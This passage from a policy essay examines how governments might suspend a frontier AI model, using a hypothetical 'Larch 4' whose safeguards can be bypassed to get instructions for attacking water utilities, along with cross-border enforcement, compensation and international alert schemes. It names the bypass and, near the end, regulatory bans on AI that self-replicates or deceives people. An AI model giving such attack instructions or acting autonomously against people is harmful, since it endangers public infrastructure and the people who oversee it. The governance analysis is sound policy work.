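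Salazar lifted the second ban on 12 October, seven weeks early, but drilling did not restart. On 17 February 2011, in *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar* (2011), Feldman granted another injunction. It gave BOEMRE, the permitting bureau, 30 days to decide five stalled applications, according to the House Natural Resources Committee Republicans' *Federal Court Orders Obama Administration to Act on Stalled Deepwater Drilling Permits* (2011). The bureau issued the first new permit on 28 February (BOEMRE, 2011). The companies had waited nine months for a permit, although the bans lasted only four and a half. An expiry date on an AI suspension would help a developer just as little if the developer then needed a separate approval with no deadline.

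Estimates of the economic damage differ widely. *Drilling ban may temporarily cost 8,000-12,000 jobs, panel told* (Snow, 2010) reports an administration official's September 2010 estimate of $1.8 billion in lost spending and 8,000 to 12,000 temporary job losses. Perez cites a later law review article that gives about 60,000 lost jobs on the Gulf Coast and a 71% fall in deepwater permits. The official estimate came from the government that had imposed the ban, before the long wait for permits. The higher job-loss figure is hard to separate from the damage done by the spill itself.

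For drafters of AI laws, the second ban matters more. When a court strikes down an order for poor reasoning, the agency can issue it again with better reasons, which is useful if the danger is real but does not help the company. Under the FRONTIER Act's rule on repeat orders, Salazar would have had to show that his 618 documents contained something new.

### Political misuse and secret evidence

Diamond, a lawyer who studies the Trump administration's emergency powers, gives grounds for fearing misuse. Excluding orders under the main economic sanctions law, he finds that Trump issued roughly as many emergency orders in one year as earlier presidents did in their full four or eight years in office. The count covers orders that contain the word "emergency", so it measures how often Trump used such language, not how often he abused it. Trump also declared an energy shortage while his administration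 was trying to stop wind farms. An official with similar freedom could punish a company for criticising the president and cite a bypass as the reason, since nearly every model has one. Merely threatening to do so might win concessions from the company.

The best reply to concerns about misuse is that officials can already act against a developer without publishing a finding, as the Commerce Department did when it used export law against Anthropic. Refusing to create a proper suspension power would leave that route open. Rules strict enough to make misuse impossible would also prevent officials from acting in a real emergency.

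This is a reason to define the power and include safeguards against favouritism. The law could require officials to explain in the order why comparable models remain available, and to keep a record of what they asked of the company beforehand. Diamond also wants judges to examine emergency measures more closely, with evidentiary hearings and wider access to government documents. Those steps would take too long in the first days of a suspension but would suit a decision on whether to renew it.

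Officials may answer such questions by saying the evidence is secret. They sometimes have good reason, because publishing a bypass would teach it to attackers, and revealing who planned to use it could expose an informant. But a company can't rebut evidence it hasn't seen, and an official with a weak case has an incentive to classify the evidence.

Courts have found ways to review security decisions that rest on secret evidence. In 2014 a US appeals court held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to give up wind farms near a Navy site, was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. The EU's highest court ruled in 2013 that judges must be able to check the factual basis of sanctions, and may disregard evidence that the authorities refuse to show them. Judges do not always defer to security claims either. Diamond notes that five courts blocked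 the Trump administration's attempt to halt offshore wind construction despite such claims.

Secrecy from the developer should rarely be necessary for AI models, because the developer has to know about a bypass to repair it. The government could withhold the intelligence about who might exploit the bypass, let a judge read it in private, and give the developer a summary.

### Who pays for a mistaken suspension?

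Companies usually bear the cost of a mistaken suspension. In March 1989 US inspectors found cyanide in two Chilean grapes after an anonymous warning, and the government kept Chilean fruit off the market for several days. Growers and importers said faulty laboratory work had lost them hundreds of millions of dollars. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in 1995 because American law largely protects the government from lawsuits over officials' policy judgements. It is also difficult for companies to win compensation by arguing that a suspension is a taking of property. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. The EU pays only for a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals.

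The argument for compensating companies more often is that a suspension protects everyone at one company's expense, and officials may suspend too readily if they never have to pay for it. A private claimant who obtains an injunction in a US federal court normally has to provide security in case the injunction turns out to be wrong, but the government is exempt.

The main objection is that officials would become too cautious about ordering suspensions. A full 45-day suspension of Larch 4 would cost $900 million, 45 times the maximum annual funding of $20 million proposed for CAISI. An agency that had to pay this after a false alarm, but received no extra money for preventing an attack, would wait too long to act. Taxpayers might also object to compensating a company for a suspension prompted by doubts about its own product.

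A reasonable compromise would be to pay compensation from general funds, and only if officials lacked reasonable grounds at the time. Legislators could also consider the people who lose work. According to *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, part of the presidential commission's report on the spill, BP set up a $100 million charitable fund for rig workers hurt by the drilling ban. Like those workers, the customers of a suspended AI model would have done nothing wrong.

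### Writing the conditions for return

An order to Larch Systems should name the fault, the version of the model, the test, the pass mark, who runs the test and when they must report. If it only required the model to be "safe", the company would have nothing to test. Suppose the Technical Panel wants to be 95% confident that the known method of obtaining instructions for attacking water utilities now works less than 1% of the time. It would need 299 attempts without a success, because if the method still worked 1% of the time, 299 independent attempts would all fail only about one time in twenty (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05).

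Even a 1% success rate may be too high. An attacker who could make 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the order should also require Larch Systems to detect repeated attempts and close the account. Attackers will also try new methods. The Panel could spend a fixed number of hours looking for them, and the Director could extend the suspension only if the Panel found one as serious as the original. Without a limit like this, officials could keep a model offline indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more tests.

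The conditions for lifting a suspension need not include a full explanation of what went wrong. After two battery incidents grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013, airlines could fly it again once they had modified the battery system by an approved method, even though the investigation was unfinished. The first company allowed to resume deepwater drilling had to show that it could drill its well safely and contain a blowout, and it had hired a firm with equipment to cap the well. Similarly, a developer that can't prove its safeguards will never fail could show that it would notice a failure and cut off the attacker within minutes.

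The authority also needs a deadline for answering a developer's application to lift a suspension. If it misses the deadline, the developer should be able to take its test results straight to a judge, who could lift the order or give the authority a few more days. If the suspension instead ended automatically, a dangerous model could be released because officials were overworked, and if lateness had no consequence, officials could prolong any suspension by not replying.

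## Can one country's suspension take effect in another?

A suspension order's effect abroad depends on whether the law behind it covers conduct in other countries, whether the authority can make anyone there obey, and whether obeying would stop the model from being used. The developer can challenge the order in the courts of the country that imposed it, but many of the people who lost access to the model may live elsewhere, as may anyone misusing it.

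Suppose an American company, Larch Systems, runs its AI model, Larch 4, on rented servers in Ireland and Singapore. Hospitals, banks and programmers in Brazil use the model, but the company has no office, staff or bank account there. Testers then find that Larch 4 gives working instructions for breaking into water utilities, and the United States, the EU and Brazil each consider suspending it.

### What a state may do outside its territory

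International law leaves states fairly free to make laws about conduct abroad. H2O's *Territorial Principle*, a page in an online legal casebook, quotes the American Law Institute's summary that a state may regulate people and conduct within its territory, as well as outside conduct that has a substantial effect there. Brazil could therefore apply its law to Larch Systems because Brazilians use the model, or because someone uses it to attack them. Ryngaert's *The concept of jurisdiction in international law* (2015) notes that American competition law had accepted this reasoning by 1945.

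The rules on enforcement are much stricter. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, quoted by H2O, the international court of the time held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" without a rule permitting it. Ryngaert explains that, without another state's help, a state can enforce its laws only through people and property on its own territory, for example by arresting someone who has come there voluntarily or seizing a company's local assets.

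American officials therefore could not enter the Irish data centre and unplug Larch 4, but they could order the company's engineers in California to switch it off remotely. It is less clear whether the officials could legally log in and disable the model themselves. Ryngaert considered it unsettled whether the ban on enforcement abroad covers remote searches of foreign computers, and disabling a model is more intrusive than searching a computer.

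Several states can have valid claims over the same conduct, and no rule ranks them. Ryngaert lists possible grounds for a claim over an internet service, such as where the server is, where people view the content and where it does harm. Some American lawyers want each state to weigh the others' interests before acting, but he warns that judges tend to favour their own country. EU financial regulators' bans on cross-border sales can conflict in the same way.

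Other governments can also resist. Some have passed "blocking laws" that forbid their companies to comply with certain foreign demands. Ireland could in theory forbid an Irish subsidiary of Larch Systems to carry out an American order. This would put the subsidiary in a difficult position, but the engineers in California could still shut the model down if they didn't need the subsidiary's help.

### An American order

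The United States can fine Larch Systems and prosecute its executives, so the company will almost certainly obey. If the order covers all use, Larch 4 stops running in Ireland and Singapore, and Brazilian hospitals lose it at the same time as American ones. The order may not bind the Irish and Singaporean hosts, but they would normally have no right to run the model without the developer's permission. Payments and other tasks that an agent has already started may still go through.

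Keeping the servers in another country gives little protection against a suspension. After the June 2026 cut-off, the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warned that hosting on French soil might help in negotiations with Washington but could not prevent the shutdown of an American service. It cited two earlier cases: Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after a US executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him.

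The weak point of an American order may be its legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds to the doubts about using export law against a hosted model. The Commerce Department explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not in itself a "release" of it. Users of a hosted model see its answers, not its weights or source code. The government could reply that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a method known as distillation. But the same regulations exclude compiled programs from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

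### A European order

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps documents and answers the AI Office's questions but usually can't switch off the model. The Commission's leverage comes mainly from fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and the company's wish to keep its European customers.

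If Larch Systems complies, people in the EU lose access. The servers in Ireland could probably keep answering requests from Brazil, since that would hardly count as supplying the EU market. An Irish court with some other legal ground could order the data centre to disconnect the servers, because they are within its jurisdiction. Larch Systems could then send the Brazilian requests to Singapore if it had enough capacity there. A country can therefore have servers on its territory shut down, but the order may do little more than shift the work to servers elsewhere.

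### A Brazilian order

Brazil has a good claim to legal authority over a service that Brazilians use, but Larch Systems has no assets there for it to seize. American courts have traditionally refused to collect other countries' fines. Brazil would have to rely on companies it can enforce orders against, such as internet providers, banks, app stores and cloud companies that resell the model.

Brazil's Supreme Court suspended the social network X in Brazil in August 2024. According to International IDEA's *Social media platform X is blocked in Brazil* (2024), X had refused to block certain users and closed its Brazilian office, and Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered it to appoint a new legal representative. When X did not, he suspended the service. Fortune (2024) reported that the telecoms regulator had 24 hours to carry out the ban and that Apple and Google had five days to remove the app.

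Brazil's ban on X cut off about 20 million users. Fortune (2024) reported that it would last until X blocked the disputed profiles, paid its fines and named a representative. Moraes also threatened anyone who used a VPN to reach X with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $8,900) a day. He froze the Brazilian finances of Starlink, X owner Elon Musk's satellite internet service, to collect about $3 million in fines. According to Platformer's *X gets banned in Brazil*, he also ordered Apple and Google to block VPN apps but quickly withdrew his instructions to the app stores.

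X met Brazil's conditions and returned in October. The ban worked because Brazil was a large market and Musk had another business there, Starlink. Larch Systems has no sister company whose money a judge could seize, and a smaller country would have less to offer in return for compliance. Seizing a related company's money is also hard to defend when that company has done nothing wrong, and Starlink contested the order.

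A local representative gives the authority someone to notify and perhaps someone to penalise. But the representative may be a lawyer with no control over the model, and a company can withdraw its representative, as X did by closing its office. If Brazil restricted payments instead, and its banks refused to pay Larch Systems, the company's paying customers there would probably leave or lose their accounts, but free users would be unaffected.

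Blocking Larch Systems' website would also miss some Brazilian users. Suppose a bank in São Paulo has a help desk that runs on a server in Virginia and sends its customers' questions to Larch 4. Internet providers in Brazil would see only traffic to the bank. Because the bank is in Brazil, the authorities could fairly easily order it to stop using the model, but they would first have to know that it was using Larch 4. Local measures also wouldn't stop a criminal in Portugal from using the model against a Brazilian water utility.

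### Could Brazil or the EU order a worldwide stop?

An authority in a user's country could try to order Larch Systems to stop the model everywhere. Courts have ruled differently on similar worldwide orders concerning Google's search engine.

*Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc*, decided by the Supreme Court of Canada in 2017, arose from a dispute between Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, and its former distributor, Datalink. Equustek accused Datalink of relabelling its product and using its trade secrets to make a competing one. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling online. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from search results, but only on google.ca, and Datalink moved the material to new pages. A judge then ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide.

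The Supreme Court upheld the order by seven votes to two. Google did business in British Columbia, so the courts there had power over the company and could forbid its conduct anywhere if necessary to make the order effective. Most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, so an order limited to Canada would have achieved little. Google had to act only where it controlled its search engine, and it admitted that this was easy. The court dismissed as theoretical the objection that Google might have to break another country's law, and said Google could ask for a change if it had evidence. The two dissenting judges agreed that the court had the power to make such an order but thought it should not have used it, partly because the order was temporary in form but final in effect, since Equustek had little reason left to go to trial.

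Google then went to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which blocked enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States (*Google LLC v. Equustek Solutions Inc*, 2017). Equustek filed no opposition. The judge relied on Section 230, the American law that protects internet companies from liability for other people's content, and did not decide whether the Canadian court had shown too little respect for other countries.

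Google took this ruling back to British Columbia, but the court there refused to change its order, according to the *Google Inc v Equustek Solutions Inc* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. The American ruling meant only that nobody could enforce the order through American courts. The law firm Proskauer (2017) opens its account of the dispute by quoting the key distinction between restricting a company's rights and requiring it to break the law. Section 230 gave Google a right to keep the links but did not require it to keep them. Google had already complied with the order, and it had good reason to continue because it had a business in Canada to protect.

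The Court of Justice of the European Union was more cautious in *Google v CNIL* (2019). France's data protection authority, the CNIL, had told Google that when it granted someone's request to remove links about them, it must remove the links from every version of its search engine. Google removed them only from its European versions. It later offered to also hide them from users in the person's home country, whichever version they used. The CNIL found this insufficient and fined Google €100,000.

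The court held that EU law did not require worldwide removal. Many countries either do not recognise a right to removal or strike a different balance between privacy and access to information. EU legislators had not clearly chosen to impose their balance on the rest of the world, and had not set up a procedure for agreeing on the scope of removals outside the EU. But the court said that legislators could create a duty to remove worldwide, and that national authorities could still order worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved.

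Both courts accepted that a worldwide order is possible, so their positions were closer than the outcomes suggest. The Canadian court allowed one unless Google could show a real conflict with foreign law, while the European court would not infer a general worldwide duty from a law that did not mention one.

Brazil could argue that Larch 4 is more like *Equustek*, because attackers anywhere can use the model against Brazilian utilities and nearly every country outlaws such attacks. But the Canadian judges stressed that their order cost Google almost nothing. A full suspension of Larch 4 would cost $20 million a day, perhaps mostly outside Brazil, and other countries might reasonably think the danger didn't justify that cost. Larch Systems could also ignore a Brazilian order more easily than Google could ignore a Canadian one.

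### Sorting users by location, nationality or account

A company that receives an order from one country will usually try to cut off only the people the order covers. The simplest way is to estimate each user's location from their device's IP address. Google's earlier method was weaker because it hid links only on certain national versions of its site, so someone in France could still see them by opening google.com. During the CNIL case, Google began choosing the version automatically based on the user's presumed location.

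Sorting users by location fails when someone uses a VPN, as some Italians probably did during the ChatGPT ban. It also fails when nobody is trying to evade it. An employee in Brazil may reach the internet through the employer's network in Texas, and a request through an API usually carries the address of the customer's server. The bank's help desk in Virginia would look American to Larch Systems.

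In the CNIL case, the EU's court required Google's measures to prevent people in the EU from reaching the links or "at the very least, seriously" discourage them. Ordinary geographic blocking might meet a similar standard for an AI model if the aim is to reduce casual use, but it would do little against a determined attacker, who needs only one connection that works.

Nationality is much harder to determine, because neither an internet address nor a payment card reveals it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, points out that foreign staff could reach a restricted model through internal tools, autonomous agents or any system that passes requests to it. To comply, the developer would have to check its own users, and either check its customers' employees too or trust the customers to do it.

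Suppose Larch 4 has 50 million foreign users and a filter correctly identifies 99% of them. The other 500,000 would still have access. That might satisfy an authority trying to discourage use, but if an order forbids access by any foreign national, each remaining user's access could be a violation. The safest course for the company is then to shut the model down for everyone, as Anthropic found in June, even though this also cuts off people the order doesn't cover.

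Sorting by account works better when customers are few and known. The developer can check a company's registration, contract and staff. The US government used a list of approved organisations to let Mythos 5 return in stages. Sorting by account is impractical for a free service with millions of users, and an approved account can still be stolen, shared or resold.

These differences explain why an order by the developer's country spreads so easily. It applies where the company controls all its servers, and if the company can't tell which users the order covers, the shutdown tends to widen. An order by the user's country normally works through local companies or a geographic filter, and if these fail, users tend to keep their access. Such an order can still spread if it requires a repair. If the EU made Larch Systems fix the fault before returning to Europe, the company would probably install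 the fix everywhere, because maintaining a faulty version for Brazil would make little sense.

### When the weights are public

The developer's country loses most of this advantage once the model's weights are public. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Suppose testers find the same fault in that model, companies run copies of it in Ireland and Singapore, and people in Brazil use those copies.

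| Order from | Whom it can compel | What could stop | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Moonshot | Moonshot's own service, its official downloads and later versions | Every copy that others hold |
| United States | American download sites and cloud companies, including for their servers abroad | Downloads from those sites; hosting by American companies in Ireland and Singapore | Moonshot's service; other hosts; downloaded copies |
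| EU | Businesses in the EU; Moonshot, if it values the market | Open sale and business use in the EU | Servers in Singapore; private copies in the EU |
| Brazil | Brazilian businesses and internet providers | Business use; easy access to foreign services and download sites | Copies already in Brazil; all use abroad |

Each of these orders would need a law that authorizes it, and American export rules may not do so. According to the Harvard Law Review, those rules exempt software that has been widely disseminated, which could well include published weights. The EU AI Act does not cover server hosts either, so an order to a data centre in Ireland would need another legal basis.

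The American order might still cause the most disruption. Frontier models with open weights are usually too large to run on an ordinary computer, so many people use them through hosting companies, several of the largest of which are American. A host can stop offering the model itself, but it may be unable to find private copies that customers run on computers they rent from it.

Perez explains that copies of a model are difficult to recall because people can duplicate its weights quickly and further training may make a modified version hard to recognise. Download sites can look for exact copies by comparing digital fingerprints, but changing a single number in the file changes its fingerprint.

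In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had developed using its users' photographs without proper consent. The agency had to rely mainly on a sworn statement that the company had deleted them. Confirming deletion of Kimi K3.1 Pro would be much harder, because it may have thousands of holders whom no authority can identify or ask for a statement.

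A ban on use is more realistic than a recall. Perez's other example is the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which the commission barred from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. Governments could similarly forbid banks, hospitals and cloud companies from running a dangerous open model, and most would obey. This would protect users from harmful faults in the model, but it would do far less against deliberate misuse, because the criminals authorities most want to stop are the least likely to delete their copies. Since authorities could not count on the model disappearing, they would also need to help likely targets repair their systems.

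### Who bears the cost abroad?

Foreign users have a strong complaint about suspensions by the developer's country. A Brazilian hospital can lose a tool overnight because of a decision by officials whom Brazilians did not elect and who need not consider the effect on the hospital. The hospital would also struggle to challenge the decision in court. American export control law exempts such decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, and the US Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. Legion, which did sue over the June order, is American.

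*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes politicians around the world reacting with panic and anxiety over their dependence on American AI. IAPP reported that Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, called the cut-off a clear case of a "kill switch". A French far-right leader said that countries without their own frontier models would always depend on other powers' choices, according to Semafor. In its own headline, IAPP rejected the "kill switch" description and called the episode probably a security challenge in need of governance. But IAPP also cited a Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading. If those officials were right, foreign users lost access because of a mistake they had no chance to correct.

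Officials may also give too little weight to losses abroad. Suppose suspending Larch 4 costs $20 million a day, 70% of it outside the United States. An American official who considers only domestic losses sees a cost of $6 million a day, or $270 million for a 45-day order. The order then appears worthwhile if the chance that it would prevent a $1 billion attack on American utilities is above 27%. If the official counted everyone's losses, the cost would be $900 million and the threshold would be 90%.

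The main reply is that only the developer's country can reliably stop a hosted model at its source. Brazil can block Larch 4 at home, but it can't stop people elsewhere from using the model against Brazilians. Foreigners therefore share the benefit of an American suspension as well as the cost. If 70% of the expected damage would also fall abroad, the official who counts only domestic effects compares a cost of $270 million with damage of $300 million and reaches the correct threshold of 90%. The developer's country can also compel the repair and obtain the company's records. Brazil may be unable to do either.

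This reply is convincing when a danger crosses borders and no narrower measure can contain it. But it is a poor defence of the June order, which restricted users by nationality instead of stopping the model or its dangerous function at the source.

The reply also doesn't justify giving foreign users no say. A suspension law could require officials to estimate the harm a suspension would cause abroad, and could let foreign hospitals and other essential services apply for exemptions on the same terms as domestic ones. It could also let foreign customers submit evidence when the developer appeals. These measures need not delay the initial suspension order.

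Without such protection, foreign governments have more reason to look for models that nobody can switch off. The French council wants Europe to build its own frontier models, but that will take years and a great deal of computing power, while open-weight models are available now. A Brazilian hospital that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own computers is safe from a sudden American or Chinese shutdown, but if the model turns out to be dangerous, neither government can recall the copies that criminals hold.

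## How could governments warn each other and act together?

A government that suspends an AI model can involve other countries to very different degrees, or tell them nothing, as the United States apparently did in June 2026. The arrangements below run from weakest to strongest.

| Arrangement | What a government agrees to do | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Tell other governments quickly about a danger or a suspension | Disease outbreaks |
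| Reasons | Explain a suspension and answer questions about it | Travel restrictions during outbreaks |
| Joint assessment | Let a shared panel examine the evidence | The World Health Organization's emergency committees |
| Recognition | Give effect at home to another country's order | Bank failures |
| Common order | Obey a body that can suspend a product for everyone | The European Commission, within the EU |

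Governments can exchange alerts and reasons, and carry out joint assessments, while each still makes its own decision, as aviation authorities did with the 737 MAX. Recognizing each other's suspensions or issuing common orders takes away some of that freedom, so governments would have to trust each other much more.

### How countries warn each other about disease

The World Health Organization's (WHO) International Health Regulations combine alerts, reasons and joint assessment. They have 197 parties, and changes bind every party that does not object by a deadline.

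Each country must keep an office that WHO can reach at any hour. According to Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* (2026), a country has 48 hours to assess an urgent report from its own doctors, and 24 hours after that to notify WHO if the event might be an international emergency. WHO may therefore hear of the event up to 72 hours after the doctors' report, although the rule is usually shortened to "notice within 24 hours".

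Officials decide whether to notify by answering four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, they notify. They can answer these questions before anyone knows the cause of an outbreak, which makes the list a good model for an AI alert.

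WHO can also follow up reports from other sources. It asks the country concerned to verify them, and the country must reply within 24 hours. If the country then refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries, so a government can't keep an outbreak quiet just by not reporting it.

WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is an international emergency, after consulting the country where it is happening and a committee of experts chosen for that event. The committee should include at least one expert nominated by the affected country, and WHO must send the committee's views to every party. The Director-General then issues non-binding temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers at airports. These expire after three months, but WHO can extend them for up to three months at a time.

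The recommendations for this year's Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo show how a review can work. WHO issued them on 22 May, and the committee met again on 18 August, just before they would have expired. WHO labelled recommendations in the updated text as new, modified or extended, so a health ministry could quickly see what had changed (reproduced in allAfrica's *Second Meeting of the Ihr Emergency Committee*, 2026). WHO (2026) announced a further update in November.

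A country may go further than WHO recommends, but its measures must not restrict travel and trade more than reasonable alternatives would. If it turns travellers or goods away, or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must tell WHO within 48 hours and give its health reasons, unless WHO recommended the measure. WHO passes the reasons on and may ask the country to reconsider. The country must review the measure within three months, and any affected country can ask for talks.

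Under a similar rule for AI, the United States would have had to explain its June order to other governments by the evening of 14 June. It would also have had to say why it could not use a narrower measure.

### Do countries follow the health rules?

Many governments don't follow international advice in an emergency. During the West African Ebola outbreak of 2013–2016, WHO advised against general travel bans. *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2016) found usable information on 187 countries. Of these, 43 barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread transmission, and another 15 imposed other substantial restrictions, such as requiring a medical certificate. So almost a third went well beyond the advice, but the rest did not, even though the advice was unenforceable and the disease was frightening.

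Governments cooperated less well during Covid-19, which was a harder test. Many banned travel selectively, against WHO's advice and without giving public health reasons, according to *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?*. The bans also penalised openness, as when many countries closed their borders to travellers from southern Africa within days of South Africa reporting the Omicron variant in November 2021. Similarly, if a government reported a fault in an AI model made by one of its own companies, other countries could suspend the model at once, which would discourage that government from reporting the next fault.

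Experts can disagree about what the science supported at the time, so it is hard to say which of these travel bans broke the rules. *Managing borders during public health emergencies of international concern* therefore suggests also judging governments by how they reached their decisions, for instance by whether they worked through an agreed set of questions. This approach would suit AI, where the science is even less settled. Other governments could check fairly easily whether an authority had tested the model, compared it with rival models and considered a narrower order.

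The three-month expiry is also weaker than it looks. Under the Regulations, temporary recommendations may not continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after WHO declares the emergency. WHO declared polio an emergency in May 2014, yet Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026) reports that WHO extended the polio recommendations again from 21 August 2026. The committee concludes at each review that the emergency continues, which is presumably how the recommendations outlast the limit. Polio is still spreading, so these extensions are more defensible than renewing an order out of habit.

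Amendments in force since 19 September 2025 added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. They also created a committee of member countries to discuss how the rules are working, but it can't penalise anyone. Governments rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" below a full emergency. That lower level would have been a useful model for AI, because most reports of a bypass would belong there.

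Eleven countries rejected the amendments, including the United States, Canada, Germany and Brazil. Seven of them said they needed their parliaments' approval first, but the United States had a political objection about national sovereignty. The United States, which has the most frontier AI developers, is unlikely to accept a common body with power over its AI companies any time soon, since it refused fairly mild changes to a system it had used for years.

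### How a bank's home country can pause contracts abroad

Bank regulators have found a way to make one country's emergency order take effect in other countries without a common body. They did this because a failing bank's trading partners usually have a contractual right to end their deals with it immediately. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, it had about 900,000 derivatives contracts. Its partners ended most of them within weeks, which made the collapse more disorderly.

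Many countries now let the authority handling a bank's failure suspend these termination rights for a day or two, which is called a stay. During the stay, the bank must keep making its payments while the authority tries to move the contracts to a healthy bank or a temporary one. If it succeeds, the partners can't end the contracts merely because the original bank failed; otherwise, they get their termination rights back.

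A German authority can impose a stay under German law, but many of a German bank's contracts fall under the law of New York or England, and a court there might ignore the stay. Governments could close this gap with recognition laws. Under EU law, for example, authorities give effect to a non-EU country's measures against a failing bank, but can refuse if the measures would threaten financial stability at home or treat local creditors worse than others.

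Recognition laws take years to pass, so the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the derivatives industry's trade body, also wrote a standard contract term. A firm that signs ISDA's stay protocol agrees to respect a stay ordered by the home authority of any other signatory bank covered by the protocol, whichever country's law governs the contract. Signing changes the firm's existing contracts with all other signatories. Eighteen of the world's largest banks signed in 2014.

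Investment funds were much less willing to accept the term, because they would have given up a useful right for little in return. Regulators in several countries solved this by forbidding banks to make new contracts without it. The term therefore spread mostly because regulators had power over one side of each deal.

The protocol has not yet had its main test. When Credit Suisse was close to failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take it over instead of using this procedure.

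### Could cloud contracts do the same for AI?

AI developers and cloud companies could adopt a similar term. Suppose Larch Systems and its hosts in Ireland and Singapore agree that if a named authority orders a suspension, each host will stop running Larch 4 for up to 48 hours, even if local law doesn't require it to. The hosts would keep the weights and logs, and would owe nobody compensation for the interruption.

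This would usually add little to an American order, because Larch Systems can switch the model off itself. It would help if the company refused, or if someone had stolen the model and was running it through another customer's account, though the hosts might not be able to find a stolen copy.

The term would matter more for orders from other countries. Brazil can't make a host in Singapore obey its orders, but a contract could require the host to follow them. Larch Systems has no obvious reason to sign such a contract, since it would give Brazilian officials a power they now lack. Like the investment funds, it would probably sign only if regulators required it. The United States and the EU could require the large cloud companies to sign, but might not want to for Brazil's benefit.

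A bank stay is also much less disruptive than an AI suspension. It keeps contracts running, and a mistaken one leaves the bank's partners uncertain for a day or two. A mistaken 48-hour suspension of Larch 4 would cost $40 million at the invented rate of $20 million a day. Banks also know in advance which authority may order a stay and roughly when, whereas countries have not agreed on what should trigger an AI suspension. Some developers, such as Google, run models in their own data centres, so there may be no outside host for a contract to bind. And no contract would bind people who have already downloaded open weights.

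A limited version still seems worth trying. The order could come from the developer's home authority, or from two other authorities that had each reproduced the fault. Requiring two would protect companies from a single hostile government. The order could last 48 hours without renewal.

The bank stay could also be applied more literally. A host might cancel a suspended developer's account, or a customer might end its contract, before engineers could repair the model. A law or contract could pause these termination rights for a few days. This would cost much less than a shutdown, and the developer would have a good reason to sign.

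### What exists for AI in December 2026

The main international body for testing frontier models is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, known until late 2025 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member. The institutes have run tests together to compare their methods, which would help them agree on how to test a model in a joint assessment. But the network can't order a suspension, and its members have no known duty to warn each other of one.

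Some pairs of countries have closer arrangements. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to share information about models' capabilities and risks, and later tested models together before release. Such an agreement is probably the quickest way to get a second opinion on a bypass, but it doesn't help countries outside it, such as Brazil.

Companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. They can warn each other that a bypass may work on several models, but they don't have to tell governments. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. The monitor relies on news reports, so it is useful for spotting trends but too slow for a warning.

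Laws require some developers to report incidents, but mostly to their own regulators. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York requires one within 72 hours for safety incidents, according to Zhang and colleagues. Neither state has to pass the report to another country. Perez found that none of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed fully explains how authorities should coordinate a stop.

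Governments have no publicly known urgent channel for AI like WHO's network of offices. They could build one cheaply on channels they already have. For example, each party to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime keeps a contact point open day and night for criminal investigations. These contacts would need access to people who understand AI models, but governments already have each other's telephone numbers and are used to answering the calls.

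### Twenty sets of rules

An alert is most useful if the recipient understands it and has the power to respond. Schwab and colleagues studied the rules of the EU and 19 countries and found that they cover the same subjects but have little else in common.

Only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold to decide which models are covered. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶, and a model must also meet tests of how advanced it is and how severe its effects could be. If Larch 4 took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, an EU alert about it would concern a model outside South Korea's category. Fifteen other jurisdictions rely on a written description, the kind of content a model produces, or both, so they have no numerical thresholds to align.

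The triggers differ too. For example, four jurisdictions treat loss of control over a model differently. Ethics guidance in the United Arab Emirates rules out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. A framework in New South Wales, Australia, calls for limits on self-replication and a real-time kill switch. Under India's guidelines, a human should approve critical actions, and the EU's code of practice commits developers not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. One incident could breach any of these without breaching the others. None of the prohibitions in the study takes effect at a defined level of capability.

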